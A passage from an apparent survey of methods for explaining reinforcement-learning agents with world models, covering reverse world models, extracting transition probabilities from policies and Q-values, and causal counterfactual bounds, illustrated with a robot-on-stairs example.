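| Reward predictor | Predicts the reward | −1 for the stairs, 0 for the corridor |
| Continue predictor | Predicts whether the episode goes on | Ends on the stairs, continues in the corridor |

The dynamics predictor makes simulation possible. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes its output as a prior, an estimate made before seeing the image, and the encoder's output as the corresponding posterior. During training, the predictor learns to match the encoder. It can then replace the encoder when there is no image (*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). To simulate a future, the program feeds the predicted code and a new action into the sequence model, predicts the next code, and repeats. DreamerV3 trains its actor and critic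 on these simulations.

A user can therefore ask what would happen after "up" and get the predicted stairs, their probability and the penalty. The model's predictions may also reveal the agent's mistakes, because the policy learned from them. If Yau and colleagues' blackjack agent had used DreamerV3, its world model would probably have predicted a five for every card drawn on a 15. However, the model doesn't match the policy exactly, because the model changes during training and the policy learned partly from earlier versions.

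A learned model can also return to an earlier moment, which a real environment cannot. *Rollback* (2026) uses this to train real robots. Its program returns to critical decisions in a world model, tries other actions and compares the outcomes to work out which decisions led to success. COViz makes the same kind of comparison to explain an agent.

### Running the model backwards

Singh and colleagues argue that a forward simulation is not enough for most users. Someone who wanted the agent to act differently often already knows what the other action would have led to, and wants to know why the agent didn't take it. Users usually can't retrain the agent, but they may be able to change its surroundings. In a hypothetical example, a robot does not respond to a pallet as the user expects because the pallet is the wrong colour. A picture of a pallet in the right colour would show the user what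 to change.

This calls for a counterfactual state, which Singh and colleagues generate by running a world model backwards. An ordinary, forward world model estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state. A reverse world model estimates p(s | s′, a), the probability of the earlier state given the action and the state it led to. They train the reverse model alongside the forward one:

1. Copy the stored sequences used to train the forward model, and remove the rewards and the information about when episodes end.
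2. Reverse the order of each sequence.
3. Pair each image with the action that led to it.
4. Train a second world model to predict the previous image from each of these pairs.

To explain a decision, the program starts from the action the user wanted and the state it should have led to. The reverse model generates a code for the state before that action, and the decoder turns that code into a picture.

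Singh and colleagues tested this with a virtual robot that makes coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava. They trained each agent on one fixed layout so that it would struggle with any change, then removed, moved or blocked an object. Users watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it, one from the moment the agent went wrong and three from random moments. Each snapshot appeared next to a generated picture of what the agent would have expected to see if it were to act correctly. In a study with 70 participants, these pictures helped people identify what had changed.

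It may seem surprising that a model of the environment can indicate what the agent would prefer. Bayes' rule shows how this is possible:

p(s | s′, a) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) × N(s, a)

N(s, a) is the number of times the training data contain action a in state s. An agent mostly takes an action in states where it prefers that action, so those states are common in the data and the reverse model favours them.

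Suppose the robot went up past open stairs 400 times early in training and reached the corridor 300 times. Later, it went up 2,700 times when a gate blocked the stairs, and reached the corridor every time. If the corridor looks the same in both cases, the reverse model should give a 90% probability (2,700 out of 3,000) that the gate was closed before the robot went up. The user learns that closing the gate would help. But if training never included a gate, the model can only return the junction with open stairs, where the robot already was.

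The data also include actions from exploration and from earlier, worse versions of the policy. The reverse model's training does not check whether the finished agent would take the desired action in the generated state. In the coffee test, every stored sequence came from the original layout, so the model could generate little besides that layout. This made the missing or misplaced object easy to spot, but in a more varied environment many earlier states could fit the same action and result.

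### What a learned model leaves out

Small errors add up when a model predicts many steps ahead. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets seven steps in a row right about 70% of the time, but fifty only about 8%. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) warns that errors can grow as a simulation moves into situations that the training data do not cover, and recommends treating imagined futures as proposals to check against real experience. Learned models are improving. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) reports that earlier models could not accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recorded data by practising inside its world model.

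Even a better network cannot learn about events missing from its data. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their reverse model depends on how well the agent and its forward model have been trained. For questions about states far from those the agent normally visits, they suggest adding exploration strategies that send the agent to less familiar states during training.

They also warn that world models can forget transitions that do not matter to the policy. Once the robot at the junction stops going up, its network may gradually lose what it learned about the stairs. Alabdulkarim and colleagues make a similar complaint about Q-values, that training keeps what the agent needs to act. A user who asks "why not up?" is asking about the route the robot avoids, where its world model may have the least recent data.

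## The case that trained networks already contain a model

A robot that always heads for the same place no longer needs information about the stairs once it has learned to avoid them. But if it may next have to fetch something from the upper corridor, the risk of falling still matters. Some researchers conclude that an agent that does well on enough different goals must encode its environment's transition probabilities, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. They have also developed a way to extract these probabilities from the trained agent. Someone could then use the extracted 25% risk of falling to simulate the upper route, without training records or a separate world model.

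### Offering the agent a choice of goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as an input along with the state. The proof derives a model of the environment from the agent's policy and goals. Planning, by comparison, derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model.

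A goal in their theorem is a list of things to achieve in order, such as reaching a certain state and taking a certain action there. The depth n is the number of items on the list. A goal can also consist of several alternative lists, and completing any one of them counts as success. The failure rate δ measures the agent's competence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

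To estimate the probability p that an action leads to a particular next state, one gives the agent an either-or goal and watches its first move. Take the robot at the junction, and suppose that someone carries it back there after every trip, because the theorem requires a way from every state to every other. The robot has to go up fifty times, and it can succeed in either of two ways:

- make an opening move up, then fall at most k times in the fifty tries
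- make an opening move down, then fall more than k times in the fifty tries

The opening move commits the robot to one of the two options without counting as a try, so it shows which option the policy treats as more likely to succeed. With k = 0, a perfect robot opens with "down", because at least one fall in fifty tries is almost certain. It switches to "up" once k reaches the median number of falls. For p = 0.25 the median is 12, since the chance of at most 12 falls is 51%, while the chance of at most 11 is 38%. Dividing 12 by 50 gives an estimate of 0.24 for p. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose wrongly only when the two options are almost equally likely to succeed, so it might switch at 13 instead, which gives an estimate of 0.26.

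The general guarantee is looser:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here p̂ is the estimate and p is the true probability. Each try adds two items to the list (going up from the junction, and the outcome) and the opening move adds one, so fifty tries make a goal of depth 101. With p = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.375 / 90), or about 0.065. At depth 2 the limit is about 0.65, so the estimate could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

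For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. So even an agent that does much worse than an optimal one must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are harder to recover. If the robot fell only 1% of the time, it would have a 61% chance of completing fifty tries without a fall. A perfect robot would then open with "up" even at k = 0, so the estimate would be 0, and an explanation based on that estimate would leave out the stairs.

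Richens and colleagues also proved that the choices of a myopic agent, which pursues only goals for its next state, reveal nothing about any single transition probability. Each choice shows only that one action is at least as likely as another to reach the goal. If all actions have the same effects, they are equally likely to reach it, so any choice is optimal. The agent's choices are therefore compatible with any risk of falling, from 0 to 100%.

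They tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the formal guarantee empty. However, these agents planned with a model they had explicitly learned. The procedure used only their choices, so the test shows that it can recover such a model from behaviour. The only evidence here that a model forms inside a model-free network is the theorem.

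The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether the agent uses them to plan. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it works without access to the network, unlike research that looks for plans in hidden activations. But it requires an agent that accepts unusual goals. The robot at the junction has one built-in reward, so nobody can ask it to bet on how often it will fall.

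The procedure recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent is competent in the real environment. If one assumes instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same queries recover that model, including its mistakes. This would be more useful for explaining an agent with false expectations, like Yau and colleagues' blackjack player.

### Random choices and hidden states

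*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their actions or cannot fully observe their environment.

If the agent randomises, one has to find out which opening move it makes more often. Its failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise it could toss a fair coin at every either-or goal and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, with an error of at most about 0.11 instead of 0.065 for the fifty tries at the junction.

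Cifuentes also found simpler questions for agents that do not randomise. The goals in the original proof cover every order in which the falls could happen, but comparing two unbroken runs is enough. For example, the robot can be asked to choose between falling once and getting past the stairs several times in a row. The probability of falling once is 0.25, while that of getting past is about 0.32 for four times in a row and 0.24 for five. A perfect robot therefore prefers four successes to one fall, but one fall to five successes, which shows that the risk of falling is between 0.245 and 0.276. Longer runs narrow the range, with the error shrinking in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

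The extension to hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, not to what the agent observes. Only the agent's opening move requires knowledge of the probabilities. After that, it can wander at random until it has made the required number of tries, and it may succeed without noticing. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing the hidden transitions. Cifuentes adds that the result may also fail if success counts for less when it takes longer, as it does with a discount factor below 1.

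### Solving for the next state

An agent with a value network offers more to work with than its choices. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, reads the next state directly from the Q-values, and a single reward can be enough. If there are no chance events, each action leads to one next state s′, and the Bellman equation becomes

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − R(s, a)) / γ

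Anyone who knows the reward and the discount factor can calculate the right-hand side and then look for the state with that value. In a small test with exact values, the method found the correct next state for every action in every state. It also works with inexact values if every pair of states differs in value by more than some gap and the errors are smaller than that gap divided by 2/γ + 2. For the robot's discount factor of 0.5, this limit is a sixth of the gap.

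The method fails if two states have the same value. In the detour world, where "up" leads safely into a longer route, the formula gives 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25 for the state after going up. Both the first tile of the detour and the junction have that value, so the Q-value for "up" also fits a world in which the robot bumps into a wall and stays at the junction.

Chance events cause a different problem, because the formula then gives the average value of the possible next states. In the stairs world, the average immediate reward for going up is −0.25, so the formula gives (0.125 + 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.75. No state has this value, which is the average of the values of the corridor (1) and the foot of the stairs (0), weighted by their probabilities.

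When several states have the same value, Adamczyk suggests ruling out those too far away to reach in one move, or using values for several rewards. Each reward gives its own list of candidates, and the real next state must be on all of them.

### P-learning

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) extends the idea of combining rewards to environments with chance events. The obstacle is that different transition models can yield the same values, which is called value equivalence. The paper's example is a maze without chance events where only the goal brings a reward. The value of a state is then γ^d, where d is its distance from the goal, so the Q-values show whether an action brings the agent closer but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to.

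A second reward can distinguish worlds that look the same under the first, such as the stairs world and the detour world. Suppose the robot also trains on a task that gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the tile above the junction, which ends the episode. On this task, going up is worth 0.75 in the stairs world, because one attempt in four ends in a fall, and 1 in the detour world.

To use this in general, Letcher and colleagues define a quantity for every possible next state s′ and goal g:

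M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

This is the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of being there. An action's Q-value is the average of M over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If M is a matrix with one row for each goal and one column for each state, then for any one action in any one state

M P = Q

The vector P contains the unknown probabilities of the next states, and the vector Q contains the action's Q-values, one for each goal.

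At the junction in the stairs world, suppose we know only that "up" can lead to the tile above (with probability x), to the foot of the stairs (y) or nowhere, so that the robot stays at the junction (z). On the original task, these outcomes are worth 0.5, −1 and 0.125. On the additional task, they are worth 1, 0 and 0.375. (The last figure is half of 0.75, the junction's value on that task.) This gives two equations:

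0.5x − y + 0.125z = 0.125

x + 0.375z = 0.75

The probabilities must also add up to 1. Without the equation for the additional task, many solutions fit. The robot might fall a quarter of the time, or never fall and always stay at the junction, or anything in between. With both equations, the only solution is x = 0.75, y = 0.25 and z = 0, so the Q-values determine the risk of falling exactly.

P-learning, the method that Letcher and colleagues propose, solves such systems by reversing Q-learning. It holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts a guessed transition model until the two satisfy the Bellman equation. This also works when the model is a neural network and there are too many states for a matrix. For models stored in a table, they proved that the process converges to

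P = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

P₀ is the initial guess and I is the identity matrix. M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix and gives the closest fit when no exact solution exists. If the columns of M are linearly independent, M⁺M equals I, so the second term disappears and the initial guess doesn't matter. Otherwise M is rank-deficient, so the equations leave some combinations of probabilities undetermined, and the second term takes their values from the initial guess. The resulting model fits the Q-values, but so do others, and it may include negative probabilities unless the program prevents them.

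### How many rewards are enough

In a finite environment without chance events, almost any single reward function is enough. Mazes with a single rewarded square are among the exceptions, but adding a little random noise to each square's reward breaks the ties. With chance events, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states, such as one goal for reaching each state.

Fewer rewards are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. If there are at most N possible next states and we know which they are, almost any choice of N − 1 rewards is enough. The junction example had three possible outcomes and needed two rewards. If we do not know which next states are possible, 2N − 1 rewards are enough.

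Training with more discount factors or more policies cannot generally replace additional rewards. Suppose an action leads to one of three dead ends, where the agent receives 1, 0 or −1 at every step from then on. If the probability of the dead end with reward 0 falls by 10 percentage points and the other two each gain 5, the action's average return stays the same at every discount factor. It also stays the same under every policy, because no policy can change what happens in a dead end.

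Continuous environments have infinitely many states, so the guarantees depend mainly on where the goals lie. In deterministic environments, the guarantees hold if the agent is rewarded for coming within a fixed distance of a goal and the goals cover the whole space and a margin around it. If the reward instead fades smoothly with distance, a large but finite number of goals can be enough. For environments with chance events, Letcher and colleagues have proofs only for agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal.

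These guarantees assume exact Q-values. Any errors carry over to the probabilities, and the pseudo-inverse can magnify them, for instance when two goals are so similar that their equations are almost the same.

### Extracting models from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues trained agents with a form of deep Q-learning, extracted a transition model from each and used it to plan for goals the agent had never trained on. They began with three versions of FourRooms, a grid of 68 squares divided into four rooms.

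| Version | Effect of chance | Training goals | Return on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | None | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Half of all moves go sideways | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The theory guarantees success in the teleporting version only with 68 goals. In the deterministic version, adding noise to the rewards helped the agents, and in the windy version, it helped that the extraction program was given the rule that every move ends on the same square or a neighbouring one. The agents planned for only two new goals in each version, and they could earn a high return on those even if some transitions in the model were wrong.

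The results for Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, are more surprising. The agent trained on only four goals, each a fingertip position, although the theory for continuous spaces requires infinitely many such goals. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Planning with the model gave nearly optimal results even when the goal was a particular joint velocity, which had never earned the agent any reward. Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents trained on goals for a few variables tend to encode the behaviour of all the variables those depend on, but they have not tested this further.

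Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent was trained on goals for position and the other on goals for velocity. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as evidence that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But since the models share most of their error, some of it may come from the extraction, which used the same type of network and the same settings for both agents.

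They also trained Reacher agents with 42 different network sizes and compared their returns on the training goals with the accuracy of the extracted models. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the networks identically. This is strong evidence that Reacher agents with higher returns tend to yield more accurate models, but network size may drive both, so it doesn't show that a better model causes better performance.

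P-learning needs the rewards, because without them it could not distinguish the risk of falling from a penalty for taking the upper route. It also needs Q-values, so it does not work for REINFORCE or A2C agents. It doesn't cover environments the agent observes only partly, which include most real robots' surroundings. Letcher and colleagues have not tested it on very large finite environments.

Many agents also train on only one reward, which may provide too few equations. The results are therefore compatible with Yau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which concerns a value estimate for a single reward. But an agent can have Q-values for several rewards without pursuing several goals. Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents follow one policy but keep separate Q-values for each kind of reward, and the equation M P = Q applies to these too. For the robot at the junction, the fall component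 for going up is −0.25. A fall gives a reward of −1, and the robot's policy never leads to a fall after the first move, so the risk of falling on that move must be 25%.

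## The case that a model of transitions is not enough

Someone with the exact transition probabilities, either from a learned world model or extracted from the agent's Q-values, can predict how likely an outcome is. For example, they know that a robot that goes up has a 25% chance of falling. After an accident, though, people usually want to know about that particular accident, such as whether the robot that went up at noon on Tuesday and fell would also have fallen if it had taken the step more carefully.

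Researchers who work with causal models argue that transition probabilities cannot answer this question, however accurate they are. The probabilities describe the outcomes of each action separately, so they do not show which outcomes of one action go with which outcomes of another.

### A careful step

Suppose that a careful step would reduce the robot's risk of falling at the junction from 25% to 10%. Over 1,000 occasions that differ slightly in the floor, the wheels and the light, an ordinary step would end in a fall on 250 and a careful step on 100. The two risks don't determine on how many of these occasions the robot would fall whichever step it took.

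| Overlap | Both steps fail | Only the ordinary step fails | Only the careful step fails | Neither fails | Chance that a careful step would have failed on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 250 | 100 | 650 | 0 |
| As if by independent chance | 25 | 225 | 75 | 675 | 0.1 |
| Complete | 100 | 150 | 0 | 750 | 0.4 |

Tuesday's fall was one of the 250, so the answer is the share of those 250 falls in which a careful step would also have failed. There could be anywhere from 0 to 100 such falls, so the answer is between 0 and 0.4.

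Both extremes are plausible. The overlap is complete if water on the floor causes every fall and a careful step fails only when the floor is at its wettest. There is no overlap if an ordinary step fails only on a wet floor, where the wheel slips, and a careful step fails only on a dry floor, where the slow wheel grips and jams. Sending the robot up a million times with each kind of step would not distinguish these cases, because every row of the table gives the same risks of 25% and 10%.

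The range still tells us something. Whatever the overlap, a careful step would have prevented Tuesday's fall with a probability of at least 0.6.

### Abduction, action and prediction

A structural causal model supplies the missing link through its noise term ε. One can use it to answer an individual counterfactual in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Abduction: work out which values of ε could have produced what happened, and how likely each one is.
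2. Action: replace the action in the equation and leave ε alone.
3. Prediction: calculate the outcome for each of those values of ε.

For example, let ε be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose that the robot falls when ε is smaller than the risk of the step it takes. Tuesday's fall shows that ε was below 0.25. A careful step would have failed only if ε was below 0.10, and the probability of that, given the fall, is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. Suppose instead that a careful step fails when ε is above 0.90. Its risk is still 10%, but the probability that it would have failed on Tuesday is now 0. The three steps are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the equation.

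When there are only two outcomes, as here, epidemiologists often assume monotonicity, meaning that the safer action never does worse on any occasion. This assumption gives 0.4, but nobody can test it with data, and the dry-floor story violates it.

Most states have more than two possible successors. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses an example with four outcomes to show that the problem remains in such states.

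| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to produce these probabilities is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each outcome, and choose the outcome whose segment contains ε. Suppose that outcome 2 occurred. With the segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, ε must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action this stretch belongs to outcome 3, so that action would certainly have led to outcome 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, ε was in the same stretch, but the other action would certainly have led to outcome 4, even though both orders match every probability in the table.

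Outcome 3 is a strange answer. The other action makes it less likely than before and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged, so why would it replace outcome 2? Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be j only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

where p is a probability under the action taken and p′ a probability under the other action. In words, the other action must favour j more than it favours i. In the example, only outcome 4 meets this condition, so the result would have been either 4 or still 2.

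They then give a causal model, the Gumbel-max model, that always satisfies the condition. It draws a separate random number gᵢ for each possible outcome from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The outcome with the largest value of log pᵢ + gᵢ occurs. By a known theorem, each outcome then has probability exactly pᵢ. To compute a counterfactual, a program can draw many sets of g values, keep those that produce the outcome that occurred, and then replace p with p′ while leaving the g values unchanged. In the four-outcome example, the model gives a 77% chance that outcome 2 would still have occurred and a 23% chance of outcome 4.

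The Gumbel-max model gives 0.4 for the careful step. The robot falls if the g value for falling exceeds the g value for getting through by more than log 3 with an ordinary step, or log 9 with a careful one. Any draw that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so every draw that makes the robot fall with a careful step also makes it fall with an ordinary one.

Oberst and Sontag state that stability is an assumption. Data cannot distinguish the Gumbel-max model from any other causal model with the same transition probabilities, and they conclude that "simply knowing the MDP [Markov decision process] is insufficient."

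Oberst and Sontag used the model to look for faults in a policy for treating sepsis. They learned a transition model and a treatment policy from 1,000 simulated patients, with blood glucose and diabetes status hidden. The new policy scored higher than the one that had treated the patients on two standard methods of estimating performance from records, but it was actually much worse. They then picked out the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the counterfactuals, would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of these patients, the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, yet all five counterfactual runs ended in a quick discharge.

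That counterfactual was useful because a doctor could see that it was false. An ordinary forward simulation would have been just as optimistic, but the doctor would have had no particular patient's chart to check it against.

### Changing a few decisions

Researchers can also use a causal model to ask which few decisions, if made differently, would have changed the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) take a recorded sequence of actions and search for the best alternative that changes at most k of them.

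They first use the Gumbel-max model to calculate, for each step t of the record, a counterfactual transition probability Pₜ(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s would have led to s′, given what happened at that step. Repeating the recorded action in the recorded state always leads to the recorded next state. A rerun of the whole sequence therefore cannot beat the original through luck, whereas reruns often did in Dong and colleagues' test with Lunar Lander.

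The search works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward available from state s in the last r steps, with at most c changes left. If aₜ is the recorded action, then h(s, r, c) is the larger of two numbers:

- keep the recorded action: R(s, aₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, aₜ) × h(s′, r − 1, c)
- make the best change: the maximum, over all other actions a, of R(s, a) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) × h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

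When c reaches 0, only the recorded actions remain. The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of changes, because the effect of a change can still be uncertain and the best next change depends on the state that follows the first one.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was symptom severity, on five levels, and the action was the theme of the weekly session, one of eleven. For most patients, changing up to three themes would have made little difference, and the gain exceeded 3% for only one patient in five. For one patient, the gain was 9.5%. That patient's changes clustered around three sessions, the earliest when the depression had begun to worsen again. They mostly replaced work on thought patterns with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up activities.

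A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because work on thought patterns is very hard when symptoms are severe. Her reason supports the advice for such patients in general, but it doesn't show that this patient would have done better. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

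### What all the causal models agree on

Instead of choosing one causal model, one can calculate the range of answers across all the causal models that match the transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this by treating each value of the noise as a lookup table that lists the next state for every action in every state. The careful-step example has four tables: both steps fail, only the ordinary step fails, only the careful step fails, or neither fails. A causal model assigns a probability to each table, and the method finds the assignments that match the transition probabilities and give the lowest and highest answers.

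The number of lookup tables grows absurdly fast. Taxi, with 500 states and six actions, has 500³⁰⁰⁰ of them. Lally and colleagues proved that in a Markov decision process one can skip the search and use short formulas. Let p be the probability of the outcome that occurred, and q the probability of the outcome in question under the other action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

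max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

For the careful step, p is 0.25 and q is 0.10, which gives the range from 0 to 0.4. If the robot had got through on Tuesday, p would be 0.75, and the chance that a careful step would have failed would lie between 0 and 0.13. The range is narrower when the event that happened was likely than when it was unlikely.

Lally and colleagues narrow the ranges by adding two conditions, stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity requires the observed outcome to be at least as likely in the counterfactual as in an ordinary forecast, and any outcome that could have occurred but did not to be no more likely. The Gumbel-max model sometimes violates the second part of monotonicity. With both conditions, the range for the careful step is 0.1 to 0.4. They apply the conditions only to the observed event, here the fall. If stability also had to hold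 for the times when the robot got through, the only possible value would be 0.4.

A transition model leaves more open when the environment is more random. In a fairly predictable grid world, the ranges for individual transitions had an average width of 0.08 with both conditions and 0.10 with neither. In a much more random version of the same world, the widths were 0.55 and 0.65. The transition model therefore nearly settles the individual counterfactual in the predictable world but constrains it only weakly in the random one.

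Lally and colleagues also searched for alternative policies that would do best under the least favourable causal model. In the random grid world, these policies had an average worst-case return of −81, compared with −230 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. We would expect some advantage, because only their method optimises the worst case.

All of this assumes exact transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the formulas to probabilities estimated from data. Suppose we know only that the risk of falling is between 20% and 30% for an ordinary step and between 5% and 15% for a careful one. The highest possible answer then rises from 0.4 to 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

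More data removes only part of this uncertainty. In the predictable grid world, they calculated what an optimal policy would have earned on 100 recorded occasions. The average bounds were as follows:

| Source of the transition probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 recorded paths | 183 | 398 |
| 1,000,000 recorded paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact values | 249 | 387 |

The gap between 249 and 387 comes from not knowing the causal model, and no number of recorded paths will close it.

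The October paper also defines a minimal robust intervention, the smallest number of changed actions that would have raised the expected return to a chosen level under every transition model and causal model that the data allow. In one recorded path, an agent walked into a fire. With one change, a step back towards the start, it would usually have avoided the fire but never reached the goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal more than 60% of the time. So the number of decisions to blame depends on whether the aim was to avoid disaster or to succeed. Calculations based on the Gumbel-max model often gave too few changes to reach the chosen return under some of the other causal models.

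### Using the observed outcome as a correction

The work on bounds concerns separate, countable states. *Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) deals with continuous quantities such as position, where the same ambiguity exists. Let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose one action produces U in two possible worlds. The other action also produces U in the first world, but produces 1 − U in the second. Both actions give evenly spread outcomes in both worlds, so no one could use a record of single outcomes to tell which world it came from. But if the first action gave 0.2, the other would have given 0.2 in the first world and 0.8 in the second.

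A more powerful world model does not help. Some generative models can recover the noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it with another action. But the paper proves that one can relabel the noise separately for each action without changing any of the model's predictions. Training therefore does not guarantee that the same noise value stands for the same physical disturbance under both actions.

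The paper's answer is to use a fact about physics. A current pushes a boat in much the same way whatever the boat's heading, so over a short time the effects of the current and the engine simply add up. The counterfactual outcome is then approximately

observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the action taken

Suppose a world model predicts that a boat will move 10 metres east if it heads east, and 10 metres north if it heads north. The boat heads east and ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres north. If it had headed north, it would have ended up about 13 metres north, which is the predicted 10 metres plus the 3 metres the model did not predict. This estimate takes two predictions from an ordinary world model and no extra training. Control engineers have long made similar corrections, and the paper's contribution is to work out when they are justified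 for learned world models.

The main condition is that the disturbance acts as a separate force. The two forces then affect each other only by moving the boat to a slightly different place, so halving a short time step cuts the unexplained share of the disturbance's effect to about a quarter.

A worn motor breaks the condition. Suppose it delivers 80% of the commanded movement on average but only 50% today. A command of 10 produces a movement of 5 instead of the expected 8. A command of 20 would have produced 10, but the formula adds the expected difference between the two commands, 16 − 8, to the observed 5 and gives 13. The correction can also fail when objects collide or when it is applied to raw pixels, where it leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat.

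The formula also fails for the robot on the stairs. If a fall counts as 1 and a safe passage as 0, it gives 1 + 0.10 − 0.25 = 0.85, far above 0.4, the maximum that any causal model allows. The method needs outcomes that change gradually, but a fall is a sudden jump from one outcome to another.

Where the conditions hold, the improvement is large. In four simulators, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup game, ordinary world models explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes. With the correction, the same models explained 86–96%. A predictor that had the simulator itself and its exact state, but did not see the actual outcome, explained about half. Observing the outcome once therefore helped more than having a perfect transition model, though the gap would be smaller with weaker disturbances. The 86–96% range comes from correcting physical quantities such as joint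 angles, which requires labelled images. Correcting the image features directly needs no labels and gave 73–94%.

When the disturbance scaled the command, as in the worn motor, the correction reduced the explained variance from about 41% to 11% or less. Sometimes the records contain a sign that the disturbance and the action interact, which is that outcomes vary more under one action than another. But equal variation doesn't rule out an interaction, as the worlds with U and 1 − U show.

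### Training on shared randomness

Ordinary records show only what followed the actions an agent took, but a simulator can also show what would have followed other actions. In *Look Back*, Kim and colleagues run a simulator twice with different actions and the same chance events, and train a model on the pairs of runs. The model learns to turn a record of what happened into what would have happened, instead of predicting a future without using that record.

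This settles the ambiguity, but only through an arbitrary choice by the simulator's programmers. One simulator might make a careful step fail when its random number is below 0.10, and another when it is above 0.90. Both would have the right transition probabilities, but models trained on them would produce opposite answers about Tuesday.

Where no such simulator exists, Kim and colleagues train a diffusion world model, which produces the next image by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. They run it backwards from the observed image to recover that pattern, then forwards with a different action. The relabelling problem applies here, so the result may belong to the wrong causal model.

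This doesn't matter for their purpose, which is to train agents with counterfactuals. They prove that any causal model with the right transition probabilities gives the right training signal on average. For example, if the careful step's failures never overlapped with the ordinary step's, it would fail on none of the occasions when an ordinary step fails and on 13.3% of the others. If they overlapped completely, the figures would be 40% and none. An ordinary step fails 25% of the time, so the careful step fails 10% of the time overall in both cases. But someone who wants to explain a single accident can't rely on this average.

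They tested the diffusion version on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. The obstacles appear regardless of what the player does, so the correct counterfactual shows the same obstacles with the dinosaur in a different position. The method kept the obstacles closer to the originals than an ordinary world model did, with a pixel error of 2.3 against 9.6. Agents trained with it hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary model, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

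### Agents built on language models

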